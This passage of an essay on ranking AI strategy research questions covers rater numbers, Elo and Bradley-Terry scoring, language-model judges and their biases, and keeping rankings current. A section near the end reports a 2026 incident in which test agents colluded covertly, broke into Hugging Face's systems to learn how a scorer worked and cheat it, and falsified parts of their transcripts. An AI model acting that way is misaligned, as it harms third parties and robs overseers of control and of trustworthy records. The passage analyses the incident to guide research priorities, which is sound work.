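| 100 | 16 ± 1.1 |

In the 2025 survey, the areas in 1st and 19th place were 5.25 points apart. Ten raters per question would be enough to separate the best questions from the worst, but even a hundred wouldn't reliably separate questions ranked next to each other. Ten is a sensible minimum, since Saeri and colleagues also required ten.

Getting ten ratings per question is feasible if the list isn't too long. The 53 respondents to the 2025 survey made enough assessments to give 54 areas ten ratings each, but because they chose which areas to rate, only 13 of the 105 areas reached ten on both scales. An organiser can do better by cutting the list to about 50 questions and assigning each person ten that they know enough to judge. Questions that still have fewer than ten ratings belong on a separate list headed "not enough ratings", so that readers don't mistake them for bad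 questions.

Everyone should also rate the same three or four reference questions. If one group of specialists rates these half a point higher than everybody else, the analyst can lower that group's other ratings by half a point. It makes sense to ask people to state each question's value as a multiple of a reference question's value, rather than how far they agree with a statement. Each person should say which questions they work on, so the analyst can recalculate the ranking without people's ratings of their own subjects.

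A second round of ratings is worthwhile mainly for questions the experts disagree on. The organiser can send those back with the range of ratings and the best arguments on each side. If the experts still disagree, the organiser should note this in the ranking.

A computer can then estimate how secure each question's rank is. It picks raters at random from the group, allowing repeats, until it has a new group of the same size, and then recalculates the ranking. Repeating this a thousand times gives each question a range of ranks. Each person's importance and tractability ratings stay together, so the method doesn't assume that the two are independent.

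The published result can then have three tiers. A question goes in the top tier if it ranks in the top quarter in at least 80% of the repetitions, and in the bottom tier if it ranks in the bottom half in at least 80% of them. All other questions go in the middle tier. In the 2025 survey, overseeing AI agents would probably make the top tier, since its interval covers roughly the top fifth of the list. Verifiable AI systems would probably go in the middle tier, with a note that experts disagree about them.

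Within a tier, a funder can choose by cost, by the quality of the proposals, or even at random. The director's ten advisers rated question B 1.4 times as valuable as question A on average, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.3, so she should put both in the same tier. If her researcher knows a lot about forecasting and nothing about computer hardware, that is a better reason to choose A than the advisers' average is to choose B.

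## Using language models to rank thousands of questions

A panel of experts can rate about 50 questions well, but collecting questions from agendas, papers and calls for submissions may produce 10,000. These form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. At 30 seconds per pair, comparing them all would take one person about 208 years of full-time work.

Most of those comparisons are unnecessary. If each question appears in 20 comparisons, the total falls to 100,000, since each comparison covers two questions. One person would still need about five months to make them. A language model can make thousands at once, and at one cent each, all 100,000 would cost $1,000. The main uncertainty is how often the model would prefer the better question.

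### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley–Terry model works for a language model's comparisons just as it does for people's. Each question has a strength v, and its chance of beating another question is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A computer looks for the strengths that best fit all the results. At the best fit, each question's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

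Suppose a language model compares three questions, P, Q and R, 15 times per pair, with slightly different instructions each time.

| | Wins against P | Wins against Q | Wins against R | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| Q | 6 | – | 9 | 15 |
| R | 2 | 6 | – | 8 |

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results best. With those strengths, P should win 15 × 4/6 = 10 times against Q and 15 × 4/5 = 12 times against R, for a total of 22 wins. The same check gives 15 for Q and 8 for R.

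Elo ratings, which chess players use, put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale:

rating = constant + 400 × log₁₀(v)

Doubling a question's strength adds 120 points. If the average rating is 1500, P gets 1620, Q gets 1500 and R gets 1380. The chance that one question beats another depends only on the gap between them:

chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of j − rating of i) / 400))

P is 240 points ahead of R, so it should win 80% of the time. A gap of 50 points means only 57%.

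In chess, a player's rating changes after every game by K × (result − expected result), where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. *Style Over Substance* (2023), a study of how people and models judge chatbots, sets K at 32. With that K, two questions that both start at 1500 move to 1516 and 1484 after one comparison. If the loser wins a rematch, it moves to 1501.5 and the other falls to 1498.5, although each has won once. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the comparisons. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) reports inconsistent rankings for this reason, and *Style Over Substance* repeats the calculation 10,000 times in random orders. Once all the results are in, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to them at once avoids the problem.

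Twenty comparisons give only a rough rating. Even if every opponent is as strong as the question being rated, the 95% interval extends about 150 points each way, and after a hundred comparisons it still extends about 70. It makes sense to start with a few comparisons for every question and add more for those near the cut-off. The choice of opponents also matters, because a comparison whose result is 90% predictable provides only about a third as much information as an even one. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes an earlier system that produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, in which each round pairs items with similar records.

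### A workable procedure

The numbers of questions below are invented, but the steps would suit most long lists.

1. **Merge duplicates.** A model groups questions with similar meanings, then checks each close pair to see whether one answer would settle both. Suppose this reduces 10,000 questions to 6,000.
2. **Screen cheaply.** Two different models look for clear failures, such as a question with no imaginable answer or no decision that depends on it. A question drops out only if both models reject it. Suppose 2,000 remain.
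3. **Compare the survivors in pairs.** Forty comparisons per question make 40,000 pairs. Asking about each pair in both orders takes 80,000 answers. The instructions should state whose decision the ranking serves, the budget and the deadline.
4. **Send 200 questions to experts.** These are the top 100 and a random 100 from the other 5,900, including questions that failed the screening. The experts shouldn't know which are which.
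5. **Measure agreement.** The organiser checks how often the model and an expert prefer the same question, and how often two experts do.

Comparing the 200 questions with three reference questions would take each expert about five hours.

The organiser can use the random hundred to estimate how many good questions the model ranked too low. Suppose the experts think five of these questions are as good as the typical question in the top hundred. Five per cent of the 5,900 questions outside the top hundred is 295, so there may be more good questions outside it than in it. The true figure could be anywhere from about 100 to 670, because the sample is so small. With a result like this, the organiser should send more questions to the experts, or change the instructions and run the comparisons again.

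### Do models agree with experts?

Google's Co-Scientist is a well-known system that ranks ideas in this way. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that generate hypotheses, criticise them, merge similar ones and enter them in an Elo tournament. In each match, the model simulates a scientific debate about two hypotheses and picks a winner. Other agents improve the leading hypotheses and enter the new versions.

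Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system spent more time on a problem. The model therefore preferred its later hypotheses, but these weren't necessarily better. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are "not based on independent ground truth". They also asked biomedical experts to rank the output of four AI systems on 11 goals. Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank of 2.36 was close to the 2.5 expected from a random order.

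The laboratory tests are more impressive as discoveries than as a check on the ranking. Cancer specialists saw the 30 top-ranked suggestions for existing drugs that might treat a type of leukaemia, and three of the five drugs then tested in the laboratory inhibited leukaemia cells. Because experts chose the five and nobody tested a comparable set of low-ranked drugs, the result can't show whether the tournament put the best ideas first.

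Two newer studies measure agreement with experts more directly. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best model judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. *IdeaScientist* presents this as evidence that models are a reasonable substitute for experts. The comparison slightly favors the models, because averaging two experts' scores removes some noise. A third expert who agreed equally well with each of the other two would correlate with their average at about 0.63. With only 50 proposals, though, the gap between the models and this hypothetical expert could be due to chance.

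For *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,000 comparisons of AI-written research ideas from 105 computer scientists, who didn't know which system had written each idea. The best model judge agreed with the researchers on overall quality 72.56% of the time, and most agreed less than 70% of the time. The models did worst on feasibility. They seem to miss flawed methods in plausible plans, which is a concern for anyone using them to judge tractability.

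Chen and colleagues' ranking was very stable. When they recalculated it with random halves of the panel, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original. But they ranked 24 AI systems, with about 500 comparisons each. A ranking of thousands of questions with 20 or 40 comparisons each would be far less stable.

Model judges may also rank questions correctly but misjudge how far apart they are. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) found that model judges comparing chatbots often recovered the human ranking, but the Elo ratings they produced were off by 27.5 to 63.4 points on average. A funder shouldn't divide money in proportion to such ratings.

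### Do models predict results?

Agreement with experts is only useful if the experts are right. Some researchers have instead tested models against the results of experiments.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could tell which of two competing machine-learning methods from conference papers had done better on a set of standard tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given extra training on 6,000 past pairs and allowed to search older papers, was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Without the extra training, it was right about 52% of the time.

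They also recruited 25 experts in language technology to judge a subset of 45 pairs. Five experts judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each, and their majority verdict was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). The system was right on 29 (64.4%), though the gap could still be partly luck. On 33 pairs that involved unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right (63.6%, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 80%).

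The scoring rule affects how these figures compare. Wen and colleagues asked the model about each pair in both orders and counted an inconsistent answer as wrong. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses the same rule and puts random guessing at 25%, because a guesser has to be right twice. So the untrained models may have had some skill that their inconsistency hid, although Wen and colleagues describe them as no better than random guessing. The human experts answered once, so guessing would have given them 50%.

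Mule and colleagues gathered 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A small model with extra training reached 77.1% on the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 without such training. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, every model scored below 50%, and the small model and GPT-5 both scored about 46%. That is well above 25%, but the small model's advantage over GPT-5 seems to depend on having seen results from the same field.

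That is a serious limitation for AI strategy, because nobody has 6,000 pairs of past strategy questions with a record of which question in each pair turned out to be more useful.

### How ideas turn out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested how well human ratings of an idea predict ratings of the finished work. They randomly assigned 43 researchers an idea from either an expert or a language model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out the ideas, then wrote short papers. Other experts scored the papers from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares these scores with experts' earlier scores for the ideas.

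| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas but ended up scoring lower. The final gap wasn't statistically significant when each idea counted once, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures.

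For ranking, the scores of individual ideas matter more than these averages. The correlation between an idea's overall score beforehand and its later score was only 0.16 among the human ideas and −0.09 among the AI ideas. It ranged from −0.39 to 0.21 across all four measures and two methods of calculation. With about 20 ideas in each group, each figure could be off by 0.4 or more, so a moderate correlation is still possible. But even a model that imitated these experts perfectly might not help much in choosing ideas.

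The reviewers' comments suggest why. Beforehand, many assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and disappointing results. People who rate research questions probably make a similar assumption, imagining a clean answer and judging its value. One remedy is to have the rater, human or model, first describe the most likely disappointing outcome of a year's work on the question and then judge how valuable that outcome would be.

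### Learning from what researchers do next

Known results are scarce, so several projects train or test models on what the research community did later. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge trained on citation counts that also works on papers from later years and from fields outside its training data. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) objects that citations reflect visibility and prestige more than quality. The citation-trained judge kept its advantage when the papers it compared had similar authors and institutions, which partly answers this objection.

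Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models the literature on a topic up to a certain date and compared the models' ideas with later papers. They did this 624 times across 52 topics. One older model, Qwen2.5, scored above GPT-4.1, but it also made broader forecasts, which are presumably easier to match. Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much of Qwen2.5's advantage came from the breadth of its forecasts.

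*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a similar test and stresses that a match doesn't prove quality, since a community can overlook a good idea. But experts who judged ideas that didn't match thought the AI proposals were less feasible and less likely to succeed than the human papers.

Predicting what researchers will study is a particularly poor target for someone looking for neglected questions. A model that does it well will give high ranks to questions that many researchers are about to study, and those questions can often wait.

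### Known failures and how to check for them

**Order.** Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first or last. One small untrained model in the study by Mule and colleagues scored only 3.55% on pairs from other fields, far below the 25% for random guessing, which suggests that it chose almost entirely by position. Suppose the director of the invented institute asks a model to compare questions A and B. It picks A in nine runs out of ten when A comes first, but in only three out of ten when B comes first. Averaged over both orders, it picks A 60% of the time, much less often than the first result implied. The director can correct for this by asking in both orders every time and counting a reversal as a draw. If more than about a third of pairs reverse, the instructions or the model need changing.

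**Length.** A longer question can look more serious. Wen and colleagues split their test pairs by whether the longer idea had won, and found that their system had a slight length bias. They also had a model suggest other superficial features that might sway the system, such as heavy use of mathematics, and the system was robust to 255 of the 289 they tested. It helps to rewrite every question on a list to the same length under the same headings. The organiser can then pad 50 of them with empty words and see whether their ratings rise.

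**A judge may favour familiar or fluent wording.** In *IdeaScientist*, some models favoured proposals from systems in their own family. A model ranking a mix of questions from people and language models could therefore favour the models' questions for their style. Having one model rewrite every question in plain language and a model from another family judge them should reduce this bias. Mule and colleagues paraphrased the winning ideas, and their trained judges' accuracy hardly changed. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and this didn't mislead their system. Both tests are easy to repeat on a sample of questions.

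**Shared errors.** Asking several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If five models are each right 65% of the time, a majority vote is right 76% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 65% when they all make the same errors. In the Co-Scientist study, all four model judges put Co-Scientist first, while the human experts preferred it only slightly. To check for shared errors, an organiser can take the pairs on which one model disagrees with the experts and count how often a second model also disagrees with them. If the second model disagrees with the experts on 35% of pairs overall but 80% of these, it adds little.

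**Knowledge of outcomes.** A model may appear to predict a result that it read during training. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues used test pairs with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and let the system search only for papers from before that date. The unpublished ideas were a stricter test. When testing a model on old questions, a useful check is to compare its accuracy on those whose outcomes came before and after the end of its training data. A large drop suggests that the model was recalling results from training.

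**Stale knowledge.** The opposite problem is that a model may rank a question highly because it hasn't seen a recent answer. Searching the literature can help, but the effect depends on what the model reads. On 600 of the test pairs, untrained GPT-4.1 scored 42.0%. Abstracts of relevant papers lowered this to 38.8% and made the model favour older ideas, while summaries of whole papers raised it to 53.0%. Even a good search will miss unpublished work and failed attempts. An organiser can test for stale knowledge by adding 20 questions that recent papers have already answered and counting how many the model flags as answered.

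### Strategic and conceptual questions

The studies by Wen, Mule, Si and their colleagues all concern machine-learning ideas, and Si's cover only new ways of instructing language models. In Wen's and Mule's studies, the better idea is the one with the higher test score. There is no comparable score for whether understanding AI arms races is more useful than understanding how to inspect a data centre.

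*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. It trained models on records of which journals had accepted which work, and these models outperformed larger general-purpose models without that training. It also cites earlier work in which models' predictions of the results of social-science experiments correlated at about 0.85 with the real results. Both findings suggest models can learn something about fields that have no test scores. But a journal may accept a paper that no official would use, and predicting an experiment's result is different from judging whether the experiment is worth running.

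Models may also do worse on conceptual questions. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) notes that model judges vary a lot between tasks, and that when they review papers they give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty. They could therefore rank a vague but original strategy question too low. It would be sensible to rank conceptual questions separately and send a larger share of them to people.

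An organiser can fairly easily measure how often the model agrees with expert opinion on a particular list, though this doesn't show whether the experts are right. If experts judge 200 pairs of questions and the model agrees on 65% of them, the margin of error is about seven percentage points.

A model whose final ratings put the more valuable of two random questions first 65% of the time would be much better at shortening a list than at choosing from it. If both the ratings and the questions' true values follow bell curves, only about 11 of the 100 best questions among 10,000 would be in the model's top 100, but about 66 would be in its top 2,000. At 77%, the figures would be about 32 and 95. Organisers who can get more expert time should therefore use it to read further down the model's list.

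## Keeping a ranking current

A ranking starts to go out of date before it is published. O'Brien and colleagues refined the list of areas for their 2025 survey in October and November 2024, collected answers from 21 December to 4 March, and published the results on 27 May 2025. A funder who consults the ranking in October 2026 is using a list that is almost two years old. How much this matters depends on what has changed since and which estimates the changes affect.

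### Why entries go out of date

| What happens | What to re-estimate |
|---|---|
| Someone answers the question | Importance, which falls to the value of removing any remaining doubt |
| The decision passes | Importance, which loses whatever came from that decision |
| AI gains a new ability | Importance, which can rise or fall as the stakes change |
| Other people take up the work | Neglectedness, and the chance that they will answer in time |
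| AI makes the research cheaper | Tractability, which rises, and timeliness, because other people's research gets cheaper too |
| A new question appears | Nothing in the existing entries, but the new one needs ratings and may push others down |

A question usually keeps some value after someone publishes an answer. In the invented example, the one-year study of question A was worth 16.8 of the 30 that a perfect answer would bring. If somebody else publishes that study, learning the truth for certain is still worth the remaining 13.2. A missed decision may also recur, for instance when a parliament reviews a law, so it makes sense to give the entry a new date instead of deleting it.

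A harm from AI can grow without research on that harm becoming more valuable. Bengio and colleagues report a large increase in AI-generated sexual images of real people and of children. But they consider the science of preventing these images comparatively mature, and they think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards. Funders may now have more reason to pay for adoption than for new studies.

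Changes in neglectedness are easy to miss because few researchers announce that they have started on a question. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), which consulted researchers and funders in ten countries, describes today's investors in AI safety as working in a fog. Directories help a little. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, for example, lists recent papers and the safety teams at companies such as Google DeepMind. An organiser who saves such a directory every year can see which questions have gained a team.

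### How the 2025 survey has aged

Before publishing, O'Brien and colleagues noted that new problems had appeared since the survey closed, such as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But one of these models, DeepSeek's R1, came out in January 2025, while the survey was still open, so some respondents may have had it in mind and others not. The top-ranked area was about predicting which abilities emerge as models grow. Reasoning models can also improve by using more computing power for each answer, so anyone funding that area now would probably want to widen it to include such gains.

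The list also had gaps from the start. Respondents proposed 16 further research directions, none of which has a rating. Evaluations of automated AI research were on the list but received too few ratings to be ranked. The other three areas in their category all ranked in the top five, though that doesn't prove these evaluations would have too. AI now does more of the research at AI companies, which is reason enough to ask experts about these evaluations again.

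The tractability ratings concern what $10 million would achieve over "the next two years". For people who answered in March 2025, that period ends in March 2027. A two-year grant starting in October 2026 would end 19 months after that.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to maintain a continuously updated survey and planned to find out whether this was feasible, but there is no sign of an updated edition. In January 2026, neither the paper's version history nor the institute's page listed anything newer than the original. A conference version has a slightly different title but reports on the same survey.

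### How quickly a ranking decays

Nobody has measured how quickly rankings like this go out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that every six months 20% of entries change enough to move the question to a different tier. Then 80% of entries would remain unchanged after six months, 64% after a year, and 41% (0.8⁴) after two years. Half would have changed after about 19 months, which is how long ago the survey closed.

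Organisers can use a rate like this to decide how often to review. If they re-rate everything every two years, about 34% of entries will be out of date on average. Yearly reviews would reduce this to 19% and six-monthly reviews to 10%, but each halving of the interval would double the work.

The calculation assumes that all entries are equally likely to change. If instead half of them never change and the other half change at a rate of 40% every six months, the ranking still loses 20% of its entries in the first six months, but 56% survive for two years. Organisers should then spend their time on the half that changes. Questions about what current AI systems can do probably belong there, while conceptual questions are likely to last longer.

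### Fixed dates or events?

Medical researchers have a similar problem keeping systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question, up to date. There was little guidance on when to update them, so Garritty, Tsertsvadze and colleagues surveyed 195 health-care organisations about their practices (*Updating Systematic Reviews*, 2010).

One approach is to update the ranking at a set interval. Perera, Bakrania and colleagues write in *Impact of social protection on gender equality in low‐ and middle‐income countries* that researchers generally update reviews like theirs after three to five years, depending on need and funding. That would be too slow for AI strategy if the 20% rate is roughly right, since at that rate only 26% of entries would remain unchanged after three years and 11% after five.

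Another approach is to look for a reason to update before doing so. Garner, Hopewell and colleagues (2016) published a checklist for this in *When and how to update systematic reviews*. *Diagnostic Utility of Non-invasive Tests for Inflammatory Bowel Disease* used their framework and updated an existing review only if it was of at least moderate quality, a short search found new studies that belonged in it, and those studies changed its conclusion or credibility.

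A similar test would work for a ranking. Before asking experts to rate a question again, an organiser can check that the entry is clear enough to be worth keeping, that there is new evidence, and that the evidence could move the question to another tier, which most news could not do.

Changed circumstances can also be a reason to update. *Exploring perspectives of interest‐holders on the use of health and genomic data*, which updates a review about research on data from people who have died, cites data sharing during the COVID-19 pandemic and the increasing use of AI as reasons for the update, in addition to new studies.

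Sometimes it is better to close one version of a ranking and start another. *Compliance With Mobile Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Reported Health-Related Behaviors*, a review of studies that question people through their phones, left out many newer studies because new reporting standards had appeared and the earlier studies were to be kept separate. Organisers of AI rankings could do the same after a large change in the technology, because an average of ratings from before and after the change would describe neither period.

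According to the same review, updates from Cochrane, a large producer of medical reviews, have taken up to 3.3 years. Living reviews are meant to shorten this delay. Reviewers search for new studies on a regular schedule, often monthly, and add them as they appear. In AI, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) combines a living database of risks with a paper that has dated versions, the latest from March 2026. This arrangement would suit a ranking too, because the live list could change at any time and a funder could still cite a fixed version.

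Reviewing a ranking on fixed dates catches gradual changes that reviews triggered by events can miss, but it can delay the response to sudden events. Bengio and colleagues held meetings in April 2025 and May 2026, and the second led to a revised list of priorities in July 2026. The revision reflected several gradual changes. For example, models that anyone can download are now an estimated three to 12 months behind the best closed models, so safety research on them has become more urgent. The revised list also treats society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse as a fourth main area of research, because incidents have shown that prevention isn't enough. But the meeting took place two months before OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and if the group keeps to a yearly schedule, its next list won't appear until mid-2027.

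An organiser who waited for events would have responded to the attack sooner, but could easily have missed the slow improvement of downloadable models, because it was never news on any one day. Combining the two therefore makes sense. Experts could rate the whole list once a year, the organiser could check the top tier every three months, and a few events chosen in advance could prompt an earlier review of particular entries.

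A language model can do much of the monitoring. Suppose 2,000 papers appear each month and 20 of them are relevant to an entry. A model that catches 90% of those 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would pass on about 58 papers, and a person could read their abstracts in an hour. It would also miss about 24 relevant papers a year, so the yearly review needs a separate search for them.

New ratings also bring new errors. If ten experts rated a question and ten different ones rated it a year later, chance alone could make the two promise scores differ by up to about five points. A new edition with new raters would therefore change the ranking considerably even in a year without news. To measure real change, organisers should ask the same people again where possible, and ask them what has changed since their last answer.

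### What the Hugging Face attack should change

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

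The list no longer needs to include the question of whether agents that are supposed to work alone would ever cooperate in a serious attack. Questions about when agents do this, and how a developer could notice early, should move up. The closest area in the 2025 survey, on detecting and preventing collusion between agents, came 17th, with averages of 4.43 for importance and 3.8 for tractability. Both might be higher today. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, which makes collusion more worrying. Researchers who can get access to the records also have a real case to study.

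Questions about stronger isolation should perhaps move less in the ranking. Part of the remedy is ordinary engineering, which needs money and staff more than new research. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reports that researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That favours research on why agents join such attacks, since many of the agents in this case recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

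Any plan that relies on a developer's own records should be reassessed, because some agents worked out how to falsify parts of their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This affects question B, because inspectors of a training run might rely on similar records. Suppose the director lowers the chance that a year's study of B succeeds from 20% to 15%, but raises the value of a successful study from 30 to 40 because she thinks the attack has made governments more interested in an agreement. B's score is then 0.15 × 40 × 0.9 = 5.4, the same as before. B keeps its rank for different reasons, which she would want to know if access to a computing cluster became easier.

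The attack also makes it more urgent to decide what access outside investigators should have after an incident. OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues for a planned two-day visit, then invited them back twice and gave them more data. It could also remove non-public information from their report. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that some drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A strategy researcher could study whether the law should guarantee such access, and the answer would be useful to officials.

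How far a rating should move depends on what the rater expected. Suppose a question about collusion is worth 10 if agents cooperate in attacks and 2 if they don't. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of cooperation should have rated the question 4.4, and someone who thought the chance was 80% should have rated it 8.4. Now that agents have cooperated in an attack, both should rate it 10, so the first rating more than doubles and the second rises by about a fifth. One of the investigators called her personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If experts write down their expectations beforehand, an organiser can tell whether a jump in the ratings reflects surprise or only the publicity.

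This was also a single incident at one company, in a test that included many tasks the agents couldn't solve, so it shows that such cooperation can happen but is weak evidence of how often it will. First reports of an event are rarely complete. The attack ended by 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues published on 26 August. An organiser who had rated everything again in July would have known much less about the agents' motives. Unless a decision is imminent, it seems better to log the event at once and wait for the first careful investigation before asking for new ratings.

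### What automated AI research should change

AI is doing a growing share of AI research. This trend has no single date, so a rule to update the ranking only after particular events could miss it.

Some questions should move up because the trend creates new decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations, which makes it harder for staff to understand and check the whole system. They want research on how to verify AI overseers and how to measure how much AI research is automated. Governments could use such measures to decide when a company's internal systems need outside scrutiny. The evaluations of automated research that dropped out of the 2025 survey should also move up.

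Other questions become less worth studying even as they become easier. Suppose new tools raise the chance that the director's researcher answers question A, on the speed of AI progress, in a year from 50% to 80%. Outsiders have the same tools, so suppose the chance that one of them answers it in time also rises, from 50% to 75%. The score falls from 4.2 to 0.8 × 16.8 × 0.25 = 3.4. An organiser who updated only the tractability estimate would have moved A up the ranking.

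AI assistance can be expensive or unreliable. Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the analysis of over a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They estimate they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. A small institute can't assume it could carry out a similar project.

### What to record for each question

An entry needs enough detail for someone else to see why the question ranks where it does and what would change its ranking. The director's entry for question B might look like this, with invented details.

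| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can outside inspectors verify what a large training run is doing? |
| Decision | Whether governments sign an agreement to limit training, with talks expected in 2028 |
| Date and raters | 1 September 2026, the director and two hardware specialists |
| Estimates | Value of a successful study 40, chance of success 15%, chance that nobody else answers in time 90% |
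| Assumptions | The researcher gets access to a computing cluster by March; inspectors can't rely on the developer's records alone |
| Evidence | Notes from both specialists; the report by Wijk and colleagues |
| Events that trigger a review | A developer lets outsiders inspect a run (chance of success); another team starts a similar study (chance that nobody else answers); governments cancel the talks (value) |
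| Next review | 1 March 2027, even if none of these events happens |
| Version history | 1 June 2026: 0.2 × 30 × 0.9 = 5.4. 1 September 2026: 0.15 × 40 × 0.9 = 5.4, after the Hugging Face reports |

Each triggering event should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened. "Inspection becomes more feasible" is too vague. It also helps to name the estimate each event affects, so that raters need to revisit only that one.

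Too many triggers would keep the raters permanently busy. If 50 questions have three triggers each, and each trigger has a 10% chance of occurring in a given quarter, the organiser should expect 15 reviews a quarter. That is manageable if a review means asking two or three people about one estimate, but not if it means convening a full panel.

### Changing the ranking without abandoning projects

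A researcher who switched projects whenever the ranking changed would finish very little. At the 20% rate, only 41% of two-year projects would end with their question unchanged. A project that has fallen in the ranking may still be worth finishing because part of the work is already done.

Suppose a study worth 10 units has three months of work left, and a new question worth 20 units would take a year. Finishing the study brings 3.3 units per month and answering the new question brings 1.7, so the researcher should finish the study first if the new question can wait three months. If the study's value had fallen to 4 units, finishing it would bring only 1.3 per month, and switching would be better.

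Funders can commit money for a project's full length and reserve part of their budget, perhaps a fifth, for questions raised by new events. They can also require a question to change tier in two successive reviews before they redirect longer programmes, with an exception for urgent decisions. This rule would delay some good changes by a few months, which seems acceptable for work that needs years of training or special access, but not for a six-week desk study.

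Why a project fell in the ranking matters more than how far it fell. If it fell only because a new question ranked above it, it is worth as much as before. If someone has answered its question, or the decision it was meant to inform has passed, even the last three months of work may be wasted, and the funder should talk to the researcher that week.

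## Testing whether a ranking picks better questions

An organiser can follow every step so far, keep the ranking up to date, and still pick questions no better than people would have chosen without it. Three tests can help to show whether the effort was worthwhile:

- **Agreement:** would a different group of raters produce much the same ranking?
- **Prediction:** when people study the questions, do the highly ranked ones yield more?
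- **Influence:** do people fund different research, or make different decisions, because of the ranking?

A ranking can pass one of these tests and fail the others. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) imagine two committees that both choose papers by counting their references, so they would agree with each other but choose badly. A ranking could also predict well but change nothing because no funder reads it. And a famous institute's ranking could move a lot of money to poor questions.

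The first two tests are linked because low agreement limits how well scores can predict later results, although high agreement doesn't guarantee good predictions. Researchers usually measure agreement as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things people are scoring. In standard test theory, a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.25 limits the correlation with later results to 0.5.

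### Do raters agree?

The largest recent study of reviewer agreement, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 research grant applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews a typical application received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take eight to 14 reviewers per application.

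These figures follow from a standard formula. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.25, the average of five ratings has a reliability of 0.63, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.77. If experts agree about research questions as much as they do about grants, a minimum of ten raters per question would just meet the standard. The 2025 survey of AI research areas had about five raters per area, so it would fall short.

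Adding raters seems to work better than choosing them more carefully. Specialists in the Norwegian data disagreed with one another about 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about. Reviewers who had to assess an application in depth disagreed about 6% less. Correcting for raters' strictness may not help much. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that differences in strictness explain only about 9% of the variation in scores at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The correction matters more where experts choose what to rate, as they did in the 2025 survey.

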